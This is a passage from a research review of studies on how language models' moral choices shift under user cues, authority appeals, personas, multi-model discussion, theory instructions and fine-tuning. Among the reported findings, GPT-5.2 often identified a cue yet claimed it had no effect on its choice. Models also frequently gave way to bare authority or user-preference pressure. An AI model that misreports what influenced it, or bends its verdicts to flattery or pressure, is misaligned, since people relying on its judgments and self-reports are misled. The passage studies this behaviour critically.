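Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, built such pairs and tested them on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. In their main task, the model chooses which of two groups to save from death. Each group has one to ten members, and the two groups differ in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness.

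The model first answers every comparison with no cue, which gives a baseline. It then answers the same comparisons with a cue toward group A, such as a sentence saying that the user would be really happy if the model favored young people. Finally, it answers them with a matching cue toward group B, which replaces "young" with "old". Each comparison is run eight times, with the options swapped in half of the runs.

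The seven kinds of cue were the emotional appeal, the user's own preference, a survey, vague hearsay, a claim about what a thoughtful assistant would favor, an assigned identity ("You are a poor person"), and three worked examples that all favored the same group.

Blandfort and colleagues also adapted two existing tests. BBQ measures social bias with short stories that leave a question unanswered, such as whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. They removed the "unknown" option, so the model had to guess. In DailyDilemmas, which contains everyday choices, the cue favors a value such as courage instead of a group.

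| | Whom to save | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift with a cue (points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average shift when repeating the baseline (points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Neutral baselines that were easier to push one way (%) | 44.4 | 39.3 | 8.8 |
| Significant effects that went against the cue (%) | 17.7 | 10.5 | 0.2 |

The cues moved answers 5 to 14 times as far as repeating the questions did, so chance explains little of the shift. In one extreme case, DeepSeek picked the old person in 47% of its answers to one set of BBQ questions without a cue. Adding a sentence that said a thoughtful assistant would favor old people raised this to 95%, and adding one that said the opposite cut it to 2%.

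Some of this movement is reasonable. The BBQ stories don't contain the answer, so a model that has to guess has only the cue to go on. In one of the everyday dilemmas, the prompt casts the model as an injured football player deciding whether to play in a decisive match, and the cue is that the user would prefer the option that prioritizes courage. Reasonable people could choose either way, so letting the user's preference decide isn't obviously a mistake. Choosing whom to save is a clearer test of whether a cue has too much influence, because a user's preference for rich people doesn't justify saving them over poor people.

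### Asymmetry and backfire

To compare the two directions, Blandfort and colleagues compute the model's steerability toward each group d:

s(d) = ln(odds of choosing d with the cue toward d) − ln(odds of choosing d with no cue)

The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A). In their worked example, a model saves the young in 60% of answers with no cue, in 80% with a cue toward the young, and in 55% with a cue toward the old. That gives

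s(young) = ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.98

s(old) = ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ 0.20

The asymmetry is −0.78, which means the model yields much more readily to pressure on behalf of the young.

A model can look impartial at baseline and still respond more strongly to cues in one direction than the other. That happened in roughly 40% of the neutral conditions in the task about saving lives and in BBQ. After a correction for the large number of tests, the shares were 43% and 29%, respectively. Asymmetry isn't always bad, though, because cues can weaken a stereotype more than they reinforce it. On BBQ questions about unflattering traits, models picked the low-income person 68% of the time. A cue toward the high-income person brought this down to 49%, while the opposite cue raised it only to 71%.

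A cue backfires when s(d) is negative, meaning that the model moves away from the option the cue favors. This happened in a small pilot with GPT-5.2, in which the model had to decide whom to treat first after a disaster: patients who had arrived by private ambulance from a wealthy area, or patients who had walked over from a bus station. With no cue, it was nearly neutral and chose the ambulance patients in 53% of answers. Adding the preference of the chief of emergency medicine moved the model toward the bus station patients, whichever group the chief preferred. The ambulance patients' share fell to 12% when the chief preferred to treat them first, and to 19% when the chief preferred the bus station patients.

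In another pilot, about visa applications, GPT-5.2 shifted its choices away from whichever religious group the office had "typically prioritized". That could be sensible, since past favoritism is arguably a reason to give the other group its turn. Similarly, when a cue backfired in the main task, the models' written reasoning usually mentioned fairness or discrimination, and the models seemed to overcorrect for apparent bias in the cue.

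Models also differ greatly in how often cues backfire. With reasoning off, about three quarters of the significant effects on GPT-5.2 went against the cue, both on BBQ and when choosing whom to save. On BBQ, DeepSeek and Llama almost never moved against the cue. All five models saw the same cues, so the backfiring is due to GPT-5.2 and not the prompts. GPT-5.2's behavior is stable in the limited sense that its individual answers are easy to change but the direction of the change is predictable.

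Asking a model to correct a bias can make the bias stronger. When models had a clear preference about whom to save, 26% of the significant effects of cues against that preference strengthened it. Cues in favor of the preference backfired less often, in 13% of significant effects.

### Noticing a cue and denying its effect

After a sample of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and, if so, whether that had affected its choice. A judge model sorted the replies. In 78% of the trials with significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but answered that it had made no difference. Nearly all of these trials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had only a few backfires when choosing whom to save, and in 92% of them it reported that the cue had pushed it the other way.

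The flat denials don't show that the model's account was wrong 78% of the time, because a backfire is a change in a rate, and many individual answers would have been the same without the cue. Suppose a cue toward old people lowers the rate at which a model saves them from 60% to 40%. Out of 100 answers, 60 now save the young, but about 40 of those would have done so anyway, and in those the denial could be true. The follow-up question can't identify the other 20. The denials are still a reason to distrust the model's account, since a model with good insight into itself would presumably say that the cue may have mattered.

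### What reasoning does to different cues

Turning on reasoning, mostly at a low setting, made the models less sensitive to social cues but more sensitive to worked examples. When the models chose whom to save, the effects of the user's preference, the emotional appeal and the assigned identity fell by 65% on average. On BBQ, these effects fell by only 5% to 26%. The effect of the three worked examples more than tripled on both tests.

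The written reasoning suggests why. Models tended to set aside a user's wish on principle, but treated the examples as evidence about a hidden rule of the task. DeepSeek, for example, inferred from examples favoring the rich that the task prioritized rich people, and then followed that rule. Since all three example answers favored the smaller group because its members were rich, this was a fair inference about what the person writing the prompt wanted, but a poor reason to let more people die.

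Reasoning did not clearly reduce the models' average sensitivity to cues on DailyDilemmas, so the most encouraging result, the 65% drop, comes from one artificial task.

### Pressure toward better and worse answers

Changing an answer under pressure isn't a fault if the first answer was wrong. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models give way more often when the pressure favors the better answer. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels each case with a correct answer. Nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, answered each question first without a note and then with one saying, without any argument, that experts or a large majority of respondents had endorsed one option.

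They compared two rates. The harmful rate is how often a model gives up an answer that matched the label when the note points away from it. The beneficial rate is how often it gives up an answer that didn't match when the note points toward the label. The ratio of beneficial to harmful should be well above 1 in a model that can tell good pressure from bad. These are the averages for the strongest notes:

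| | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate | Average of the models' ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral questions | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are "direction-blind" about morality. But their moral questions are a poor test of this, because the models' first answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a label has no connection to a model's moral judgments, sorting its answers into "right" and "wrong" by that label splits them at random. The rates for the two groups will then be equal however discerning the model is.

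To exclude ambiguous cases, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed. The models' answers to these questions matched the labels only about 51% of the time, which seems strange given how many models agreed. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports much higher scores, between 73% and 84%, for three models on the same benchmark's questions about duty and justice. Something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan converted the questions to a two-option format. Until someone repeats the test with labels that models can predict, we can learn little from the ratio of 1.04.

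A bare endorsement of a different answer led Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to change their first moral answer 10% to 15% of the time, and GPT-4o mini over 60% of the time. An instruction not to conform to outside opinion without evidence cut the average from 37% to about 17%.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning raised the average to 51% and more than doubled GPT-4o's rate. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning makes social cues less influential. The kind of question may explain the difference. Kim and Flanigan's notes describe an option as the correct answer, so a model that reasons may treat the endorsement as evidence. On BBQ, where the model also has to guess at an answer, reasoning also made surveys and hearsay more influential. It made them less influential when models chose whom to save, which the prompt presents as a matter of preference.

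### Which theories models move between

Huang and colleagues looked at what happens to the moral theory inside a model's reasoning. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about 1,200 cases in four fixed steps. A scoring model then divided 100 points for each step among five theories: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two that base morality on agreement between people. These theories had the highest average score at each step:

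| Step | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the moral issue | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Deontology |
| Consider intentions and context | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Virtue ethics |
| Evaluate from several perspectives | Utilitarianism | Utilitarianism | Utilitarianism |
| Reach a judgment | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Utilitarianism |

Without any pressure, the leading theory changed at 55% to 58% of transitions between steps, and only about one answer in six kept the same theory throughout. Many changes were probably slight, because the leading theory typically received just 35 of the 100 points. The turn to utilitarianism at the third step may also come from the prompt, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, since asking for several perspectives encourages a model to consider who gains and who loses.

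They then tested persuasion on 40 of these pieces of reasoning from the two open models, Llama and Qwen. Half had kept to one theory and half had switched. Each model saw its initial judgment again, followed by one of three appeals, and reported whether its judgment had changed:

| Appeal | Kept one theory | Switched theories |
|---|---|---|
| Studies show better overall outcomes | 40% | 80% |
| Leading ethicists disagree | 95% | 100% |
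| Think of those who would suffer | 70% | 85% |

The claim about outcomes, which comes closest to a moral argument, was the least persuasive. The appeal to authority, which cited a panel of ethicists from famous universities and a named philosopher such as Peter Singer, almost always worked. These rates are upper bounds, because even a modified judgment counted as a change, and some appeals recommended only a vague shift, such as a more flexible ethical stance, which a model can accept without reversing its judgment. There was also no control in which the model was asked to reconsider without an appeal, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

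The gap between the two columns is more informative. It suggests that a judgment is easier to change when the reasoning behind it shifts between moral theories, but each group had only 20 pieces of reasoning, so the result needs to be replicated. The rates count only changed judgments, so they don't show whether a model that changes its judgment to agree with the ethicists becomes more utilitarian, more deontological or neither.

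### Assigned characters

An assigned character differs from the other influences because a model that plays a devout grandmother well ought to answer as she would. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different characters. Each model rated all 30 questions from 0 to 5, ten times per character.

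Their two measures separate the variation within a role from the variation between roles:

robustness R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers to the same question in the same role)

susceptibility S = average, over questions, of the standard deviation between the roles' mean ratings

A model that always rates a question 5 when it plays a nun and 1 when it plays a smuggler would have high susceptibility but infinite robustness, because its ratings never vary within a role. Robustness here means that the model's ratings are repeatable, not that the model resists the role.

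Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness, about 108, and DeepSeek V3 the lowest, about 3.3. Repeated ratings typically varied by 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for DeepSeek V3. Susceptibility varied much less between models, from 0.66 in GPT-4o mini to 1.04 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two Claude models were in the middle at 0.75. Their ratings changed with the assigned character about as much as other models' did, but were almost identical each time the same character was repeated.

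The changes could be large. Averaged over the models, one character raised the rating for authority from 2.6 to 4.6 and for sanctity from 2.0 to 4.4, while the rating for care hardly changed. Models give authority and sanctity little weight by default, but this pattern disappears when a role calls for something else, at least on a questionnaire. Jung and colleagues found that scores on this questionnaire are a poor guide to the advice a model gives.

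Differences between companies explained 96% of the variance in the logarithm of models' robustness. This is a strong result even with only 15 models, because sorting them at random into six groups of the same sizes would explain about 36% on average. Model size made no consistent difference. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, where companies' methods differ. Differences between companies explained only 54% of the variance in susceptibility, which is not clearly more than chance. Costa and colleagues infer that susceptibility comes mainly from pretraining, where companies use similar text.

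Neither inference is secure. Besides post-training, models from one company share pretraining data, architecture and serving software, any of which could affect how repeatable their answers are. The experiment also used a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Robustness grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, so small differences in how strongly a model favors its top answer become large differences in the score.

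The argument about susceptibility is even weaker. If every company trains its models to follow role-play instructions, post-training would make susceptibility similar across companies. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would test both claims much better, but Costa and colleagues didn't do this.

### Discussion with other models

Group discussion makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether it has the same effect on language models. They used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and three Qwen models. Working alone, a model wrote an argument about a dilemma and rated how acceptable the harmful act was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds to try to reach consensus, and then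 each gave a private final rating.

Models gave higher ratings in groups when the dilemma involved harming someone directly, as in the footbridge case. The estimated effect was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. Ratings did not change significantly for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. All six models shifted, Gemma the most, though GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three.

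In one published discussion, two copies of a model consider a wartime doctor who demands one of a parent's two children for a fatal experiment and will take both if the parent refuses. The first copy rates handing over a child at 2. The second praises its analysis and gives a 3. The first then moves to 4 and the second to 5, and they stay at those ratings while thanking each other. Neither adds much new about the outcomes. The rise in ratings looks at least as much like mutual agreeableness as like utilitarian reasoning.

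The comparison between single models and groups also changes several things at once. A single model answered once, while a group wrote pages of text and was instructed to reach consensus. Having a single model reconsider its answer six times would show whether the other participants matter or only the longer text. Starting some discussions from a high rating would show whether groups drift toward accepting harm or follow the first speaker's direction.

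"Utilitarian" is also a doubtful label for the shift. On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, five of the six models became significantly more accepting of harm as a means when they were in pairs or threes. Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartial concern also rose when they pooled the models, but in their results for individual models, it fell significantly in three and rose significantly in none. Kahane warned against calling greater tolerance of harm utilitarian when it comes without greater concern for everyone's welfare.

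## Instructions to reason by a moral theory

A prompt can also tell the model to reason by a named moral theory. If the model follows the instruction, its reasons should change, but its verdict may stay the same. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives the example of deceiving a friend. A follower of Kant's deontology refuses because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and a utilitarian may refuse because the lie would reduce overall well-being. The two disagree when a lie would save a life. Testing whether an instruction changes more than the model's vocabulary therefore requires cases where the theory and the model's default lead to different choices.

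*Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023), an early study of this kind, tested five GPT models on four dilemmas, first with no policy in the prompt and then with stated policies. The policies came in opposite pairs, such as one that ranked value A above value B and another that ranked B above A. A model that ignores the policies can match one of a pair by accident, but it can't match both when they call for different choices.

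### Reasons follow the instruction

Models readily give reasons from a moral theory when told to use it. Xu and Sun asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B for a decision and a short explanation. The prompt was either neutral or told the model to apply Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the well-being it produces. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on each theory, based on whether the answer applied the theory's standard to the case and used it to support the conclusion. Mentioning the theory's name earned no credit. In all three models, each instruction raised the score for its own theory and lowered the score for the other, which activation steering failed to do. The difference between the two scores moved by 0.75 to 1 point. Naming a theory worked about as well as defining it, so the models must already have learned what the theories are.

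The main test used only eight situations, and a second judge agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores. The scores also measure only the reasoning in an answer, not the verdict.

*MoReBench* (2025) studied a similar question with stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning within five theories, with 30 cases for each, and a judge model checked the models' written reasoning against them. The average score was 65.9% for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. One possible reason is that academic writing discusses Kantian deontology and utilitarianism more.

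On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. That gap probably exaggerates the difference in understanding, because longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion and closed models such as Gemini usually provide only a summary of their reasoning. The absolute scores are uncertain too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found that 44% of the rubrics in the main benchmark violated the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

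### Instructions that rank harms

*CORDA* tests choices instead of reasons. Its 90 dilemmas cover trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, conflicts between people, and choices between humans, animals and robots. Ten models with 4 to 26 billion parameters, among them Gemma 4 26B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B, faced each dilemma with no guidance and then with a ranked list of rules to follow strictly. There were four rankings:

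| Ranking | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| Utility | Minimize harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots |
| Utility with self-preservation | The same, with the agent's own survival between animals and robots |
| Dual-process | Avoid direct personal harm to humans, then minimize total harm to humans; then the same two rules for animals, and then for robots |
| Dual-process with self-preservation | The same, with the agent's own survival just above the last rule |

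Four of the cases weigh one life against five but differ in how the one person dies. All ten models diverted the trolley in over 90% of runs. In the footbridge case, nine of the ten kept to their default against direct harm and refused to push the man in most runs, even when the prompt explicitly ranked minimizing human harm first. They were even less willing to throw someone off an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs.

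The study's broader claim, that nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm first by default, rests on its scoring method. The score for a ranking is a weighted average:

score = Σ wᵢMᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Mᵢ measures how well a model's choices satisfy rule i, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest rule has a weight of 1. Each higher rule has a weight of (1 + the sum of all the weights below it) / β, where β is the smallest change in a rule's satisfaction that the score is meant to register.

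Suppose β is 0.1 and a model refuses to push the man. Two rules of the dual-process ranking apply, with weights of 20 and 1. The refusal fully satisfies the higher-ranked rule, so it scores at least 20/21, or about 0.95, no matter how many people die. Under the utility ranking, only the rule to minimize harm to humans applies, and the same refusal scores badly.

*CORDA* warns against comparing scores across rankings, since some rankings are easier to satisfy than others. But its evidence for a dual-process default is such a comparison. Without instructions, nine models' choices scored highest on the dual-process ranking, and those of the one exception, Llama 3.1 8B, scored highest on utility. The refusals to push are better evidence because they don't depend on the weights.

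### Why prohibitions look easier than comparisons

When the prompt included a ranking, most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the dual-process ranking and between 0.72 and 0.93 on utility. The weights account for some of that gap, but scores on individual rules showed a similar pattern. Nearly every model satisfied the rule against direct harm to humans, but models differed more on the rule to minimize the number harmed, with the better models scoring higher.

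*CORDA* attributes this to what each rule requires of a model. To obey a prohibition, a model only has to recognize that an option is forbidden, but to minimize harm, it has to work out who suffers under every option, including doing nothing, and compare the totals. This explanation is plausible for a case with several humans, animals and robots, but poor for the footbridge case. The numbers there are the same as in the lever case, and all ten models chose to save the five when they could do it with the lever.

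A simpler explanation is that models already do what the prohibition requires, so they would leave the man alone with or without it. The rule to minimize harm, by contrast, sometimes requires an act that models avoid. *CORDA* also counts a refusal to answer as doing nothing, which satisfies the prohibition. GPT-OSS-20B refused 19% of all prompts and 28.9% of the medical ones, so some of its apparent compliance was not a moral choice. The other nine models refused less than 2.6% of the time.

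### Right by default, correctable and uncorrectable

For every combination of model, dilemma and ranking, *CORDA* compared the model's usual choice with the best choice under the ranking. A combination is right by default if the model makes the best choice with and without the instruction. It is correctable if the model makes the best choice only when instructed, and uncorrectable if it makes the wrong choice both times. Every model had combinations of all three kinds.

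| | Right by default | Correctable | Uncorrectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | about 26% | 60.0% | 14.0% |
| Command-R 7B | about 26% | 47.0% | 27.4% |

The other models had uncorrectable rates between these two. Medical cases were uncorrectable most often (31.0%), and choices between humans, animals and robots were the most correctable (68.3%). By default, models strongly preferred to avoid direct harm in both kinds of case, so the strength of a default preference doesn't reliably predict how well it resists an instruction.

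The percentages are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Two of the four rankings put avoiding direct harm first. If nine models already prioritize this by default, they should choose correctly without the instruction in about half of the combinations, not a quarter. Adding a ranking also raised the models' average scores by only 0.013 to 0.050, a very small gain if the instruction corrected half of all choices. The scheme also has no class for a model that chooses correctly without the instruction but incorrectly with it. The percentages are best read as a rough sign that instructions change many choices and leave a substantial minority unchanged.

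When an instruction fails to correct a model's choice, the cause may be poor reasoning rather than a moral default. In one dilemma, Command-R 7B had to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots in a burning building. The prompt ranked harm to humans first and harm to robots second. The model chose to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, which the ranking ruled out. Its explanation repeated that harm to humans was the highest priority and added that the robots could help in future rescues. *CORDA* interprets this as the model bending its reasoning to defend its default. But a default of avoiding direct harm would have spared the worker, so the choice looks more like poor reasoning by a small model.

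### Ten framings of the trolley problem

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 larger models, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on 27 dilemmas from an online collection called Absurd Trolley Problems. The system prompt described the model as an ethics expert and, in nine of the ten framings, named a philosophy to guide it. The model had to answer yes (pull the lever) or no and then explain its choice. The researchers marked an answer as contradictory when the explanation argued against the choice.

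| Framing | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| None (default) | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obedience to law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Each row covers 378 answers, so the margin of error on the difference between two rows is at most about 7 points. The utilitarian instruction raised the rate by 16 points, so it clearly changed verdicts as well as vocabulary. The deontological instruction lowered it by 3 points, which could be chance.

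That small change doesn't show that models ignored the deontological instruction, because many of the dilemmas involve no conflict between a duty and a better outcome. In one, pulling the lever saves five people and destroys the Mona Lisa, and few deontologists would object. Larger effects appeared in individual dilemmas. When pulling the lever meant dying to save five others, every model pulled it by default and under the utilitarian instruction, but only 69% did under the deontological one. Most deontologists think such a sacrifice is admirable but not required, so this change is in the right direction, though it rests on only about one answer from each model.

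### When the rule reaches only the explanation

Under the deontological instruction, about 53 of the 378 explanations argued against the model's own choice, compared with about 30 by default and 19 under the utilitarian instruction. Ding and colleagues report that the deontological rules often included never harming innocents, but that models switched to weighing outcomes when the stakes were high, so the explanation cited the rule while the choice went against it.

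The contradictions may come partly from the order of the answer. The prompt asked for the yes or no before the explanation, so, as in the car cases, a model may have been justifying a choice it had already made. Asking for the explanation first would show how much the order matters. The length of the instruction is a less likely contributor. The utilitarian instruction was a single sentence and the deontological one was a list, but the virtue ethics instruction also contained several rules and produced few contradictions.

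The 14% probably understates how often the rule failed to guide the choice. Even when the explanation and the choice agree, the model may have made its default choice and then found a duty that fit. This is easy to do with deontology, which includes duties to rescue people as well as duties not to harm them.

In both this study and *CORDA*, models followed an instruction less reliably when it went against what they would have done anyway. This explains the apparent conflict between these results and *CORDA*, where prohibitions were easier to follow than instructions to minimize harm. Most models pull a lever to save five people but refuse to push a man off a bridge. A utilitarian instruction therefore agrees with their default in the lever case and opposes it in the bridge case, while a ban on harming innocents does the reverse.

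A hint at a theory can have the same partial effect. In one case from Nokhiz and colleagues, a library manager must divide a limited budget between busy and quiet branches. The prompt included an argument that an even split would reduce total library use. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that funding the busy branches might do the most good from a utilitarian perspective, but it favored meeting the needs of every branch. The prompt hadn't told the model to be a utilitarian, so the answer didn't violate an instruction, but counting utilitarian phrases would have misclassified it as utilitarian.

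### Do stated reasons match decisions?

Kasat and colleagues found gaps of this kind in some of their 13 models, but in most, reasons and decisions broadly matched. Across more than 600 answers, the Kohlberg stage of a model's reasoning was fairly strongly associated with its choice of action (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). The match was closest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained to reason at length.

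Telling a model to answer as a moral philosopher raised the average stage from 5.20 to 5.61 on a six-stage scale. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the mismatches persisted. However, the score had little room to rise, and "moral philosopher" doesn't name a theory that could change a verdict.

Another weakness in the measure of mismatch is that one of the study's analyses assumes high-stage reasoning should lead to breaking a rule. But Kohlberg's highest stage is about acting on universal principles, and a Kantian who tells a patient the truth on principle is following a rule. Some of the apparent mismatches may therefore be coherent deontology. Cases in which an explanation directly contradicts the choice are stronger evidence, because they require no assumption about which action suits which stage.

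### Assistants built to hold one theory

Single answers don't show whether a model can keep to a theory in conversation. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two assistants on GPT-4o, one with deontological principles and one with utilitarian ones. Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the assistants. In the first experiment, 124 people had 6,106 exchanges, or about two or three per person on each dilemma.

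Lyu and colleagues report that the assistants reliably answered in line with their principles in a validation study, though the main text gives no error rate. People who talked to an assistant shifted their own judgments toward its theory, and the shift was still present two weeks later. Since the two groups shifted in different ways, the assistants must have argued differently enough for users to notice.

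That is good evidence that GPT-4o can argue for an assigned theory over a short exchange, but weaker evidence about the model's verdicts, because the users made the final judgment on each dilemma. An assistant could argue well for utilitarianism and still refuse to push the man if it had to decide. The exchanges were also too short to show whether the model would keep arguing for its assigned theory through a long conversation in which the user argues back.

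### What an obeyed instruction proves

A model that reasons well as a Kantian in one conversation and as a utilitarian in the next can represent both theories and apply either on request. This is evidence that its default style of moral reasoning is not the only one it has. We can learn little from it about how firmly training fixed the default, which returns once the instruction is removed.

Failures are more informative, because only the disposition view predicts that traces of the old style will remain despite an instruction. Ding and colleagues found models whose explanations followed the new theory but whose choices didn't, and the models in *CORDA* mostly still refused to push the man when an instruction required it. Both results favor the disposition view, at least in cases of directly harming someone.

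The evidence covers only the models and cases tested. The small models in *CORDA* sometimes failed because they reasoned badly, and none of the models in either study is among the strongest of late 2026. Models may also refuse to push someone off a bridge because their safety training overrides many kinds of instructions, in which case the refusal reveals little about how they weigh duties against outcomes in other situations. For choices that don't require direct harm, such as whether to pull a lever, a sentence or a short list of rules often changed the verdict.

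## Whether fine-tuning on a moral theory carries over to new cases

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers without an instruction in every prompt, but the model may learn less than its trainers intended. Training on a hundred dilemmas with utilitarian answers could teach it to compare outcomes, or only that the right answer is usually the one that breaks a rule. Either lesson would produce good scores on the training cases. Testing on held-out cases can distinguish the two only if they lead to different answers on those cases.

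### Moral rewards in simple games

The first experiments of this kind used games instead of moral dilemmas. In 2024, researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the other gets none. The prompt did not name the game, and it called the moves "action1" and "action2", which made it harder for the model to repeat textbook answers.

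The researchers used reinforcement learning with several rewards. A utilitarian reward equaled the two players' combined points. A deontological reward was -3 whenever the model defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, and zero otherwise. A selfish reward counted only the model's own points. Each version of the model learned roughly the behavior that scored best under its reward. The deontological one almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian one learned to cooperate with an opponent that copied its last move.

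Another test used four other games, with new names for the moves. The deontological model almost always followed its rule. The utilitarian model cooperated in nearly every round, even in a game where a utilitarian would defect because each player gets 4 points if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate. In the training game, cooperating raised the combined total by 2 points whatever the opponent did, so the model would have earned the same reward whether it learned to maximize the total or simply to cooperate.

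Changes to the prompt exposed other shortcuts. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating, so it looked moral. When they replaced the points with an everyday choice, such as cleaning the house with a flatmate or waiting for the flatmate to do it alone, the models chose more randomly but still leaned in the trained direction.

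In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), Lu, Chen and Hansen used supervised fine-tuning instead. They worked out the best moves for a self-interested player and for a morally motivated one, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce them. Their training data also came from a single game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn.

In 2026, *Pedagogical Games* reported that a model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to give to a shared pot. Training on two-player reciprocity games, a type that includes the prisoner's dilemma, did not carry over. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability. Utilitarians and deontologists would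 usually both welcome fewer harmful actions, so the result doesn't show that the model learned either theory.

### From games to dilemmas

In *MoralReason*, An and Du took 680 ambiguous written dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues, each with two possible actions. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and used the action it chose as that theory's answer. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy combatant cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian answer is to kill the combatant, and the answer for the other two theories is to refuse.

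The theories disagreed on 171 scenarios. An and Du used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. They first used supervised fine-tuning on all three theories' answers to teach Qwen3-4B-Base to write its reasoning before its decision, then trained a separate copy for each theory. Each copy wrote four answers to each training scenario, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if the decision was unclear. Each of the theory's keywords earned 0.3 points, up to 2 in total, which was too little to make up for a wrong choice.

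The test prompt named no theory and only asked the model to choose the most appropriate action. These are the best scores during training, on a scale where the three theories add up to 1:

| Score for | Before training | After utilitarian training | After deontological training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 | 0.265 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.014 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.022 | 0.079 |

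When An and Du trained the model toward virtue ethics, its score for that theory never rose above the starting value. They conclude from the other two runs that training can make models internalize a moral framework and apply it to new situations.

### What a score of 0.964 means

A score of 0.964 looks as if the model gave the utilitarian answer in 96% of cases, but it doesn't mean that. An and Du first compute a raw share for each theory, which is roughly the fraction of test cases where the model picks that theory's action. They then convert the three raw shares with a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into shares of 1:

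score(f) = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ)

Here s_f is the raw share for theory f, the sum runs over all three theories, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The smaller τ is, the more the formula exaggerates differences between the raw shares.

An and Du don't report the value of τ, but their results limit it. Dividing one score by another and taking the logarithm gives the gap between the raw shares:

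(s_util − s_deont) / τ = ln(0.964 / 0.014) ≈ 4.23

Raw shares lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't be more than 1, and τ must be below 0.24. They mention a temperature of 0.1 for evaluation, which probably refers to how randomly the model picks its words. If τ was also 0.1, the gap was only 0.42. The table shows what the main results would mean at that value and at the largest possible one:

| Comparison | Raw gap if τ = 0.1 | Raw gap if τ = 0.236 |
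|---|---|---|
| Before training: virtue ethics over either other theory | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| After utilitarian training: utilitarianism over deontology | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| After deontological training: deontology over utilitarianism | 0.09 | 0.21 |

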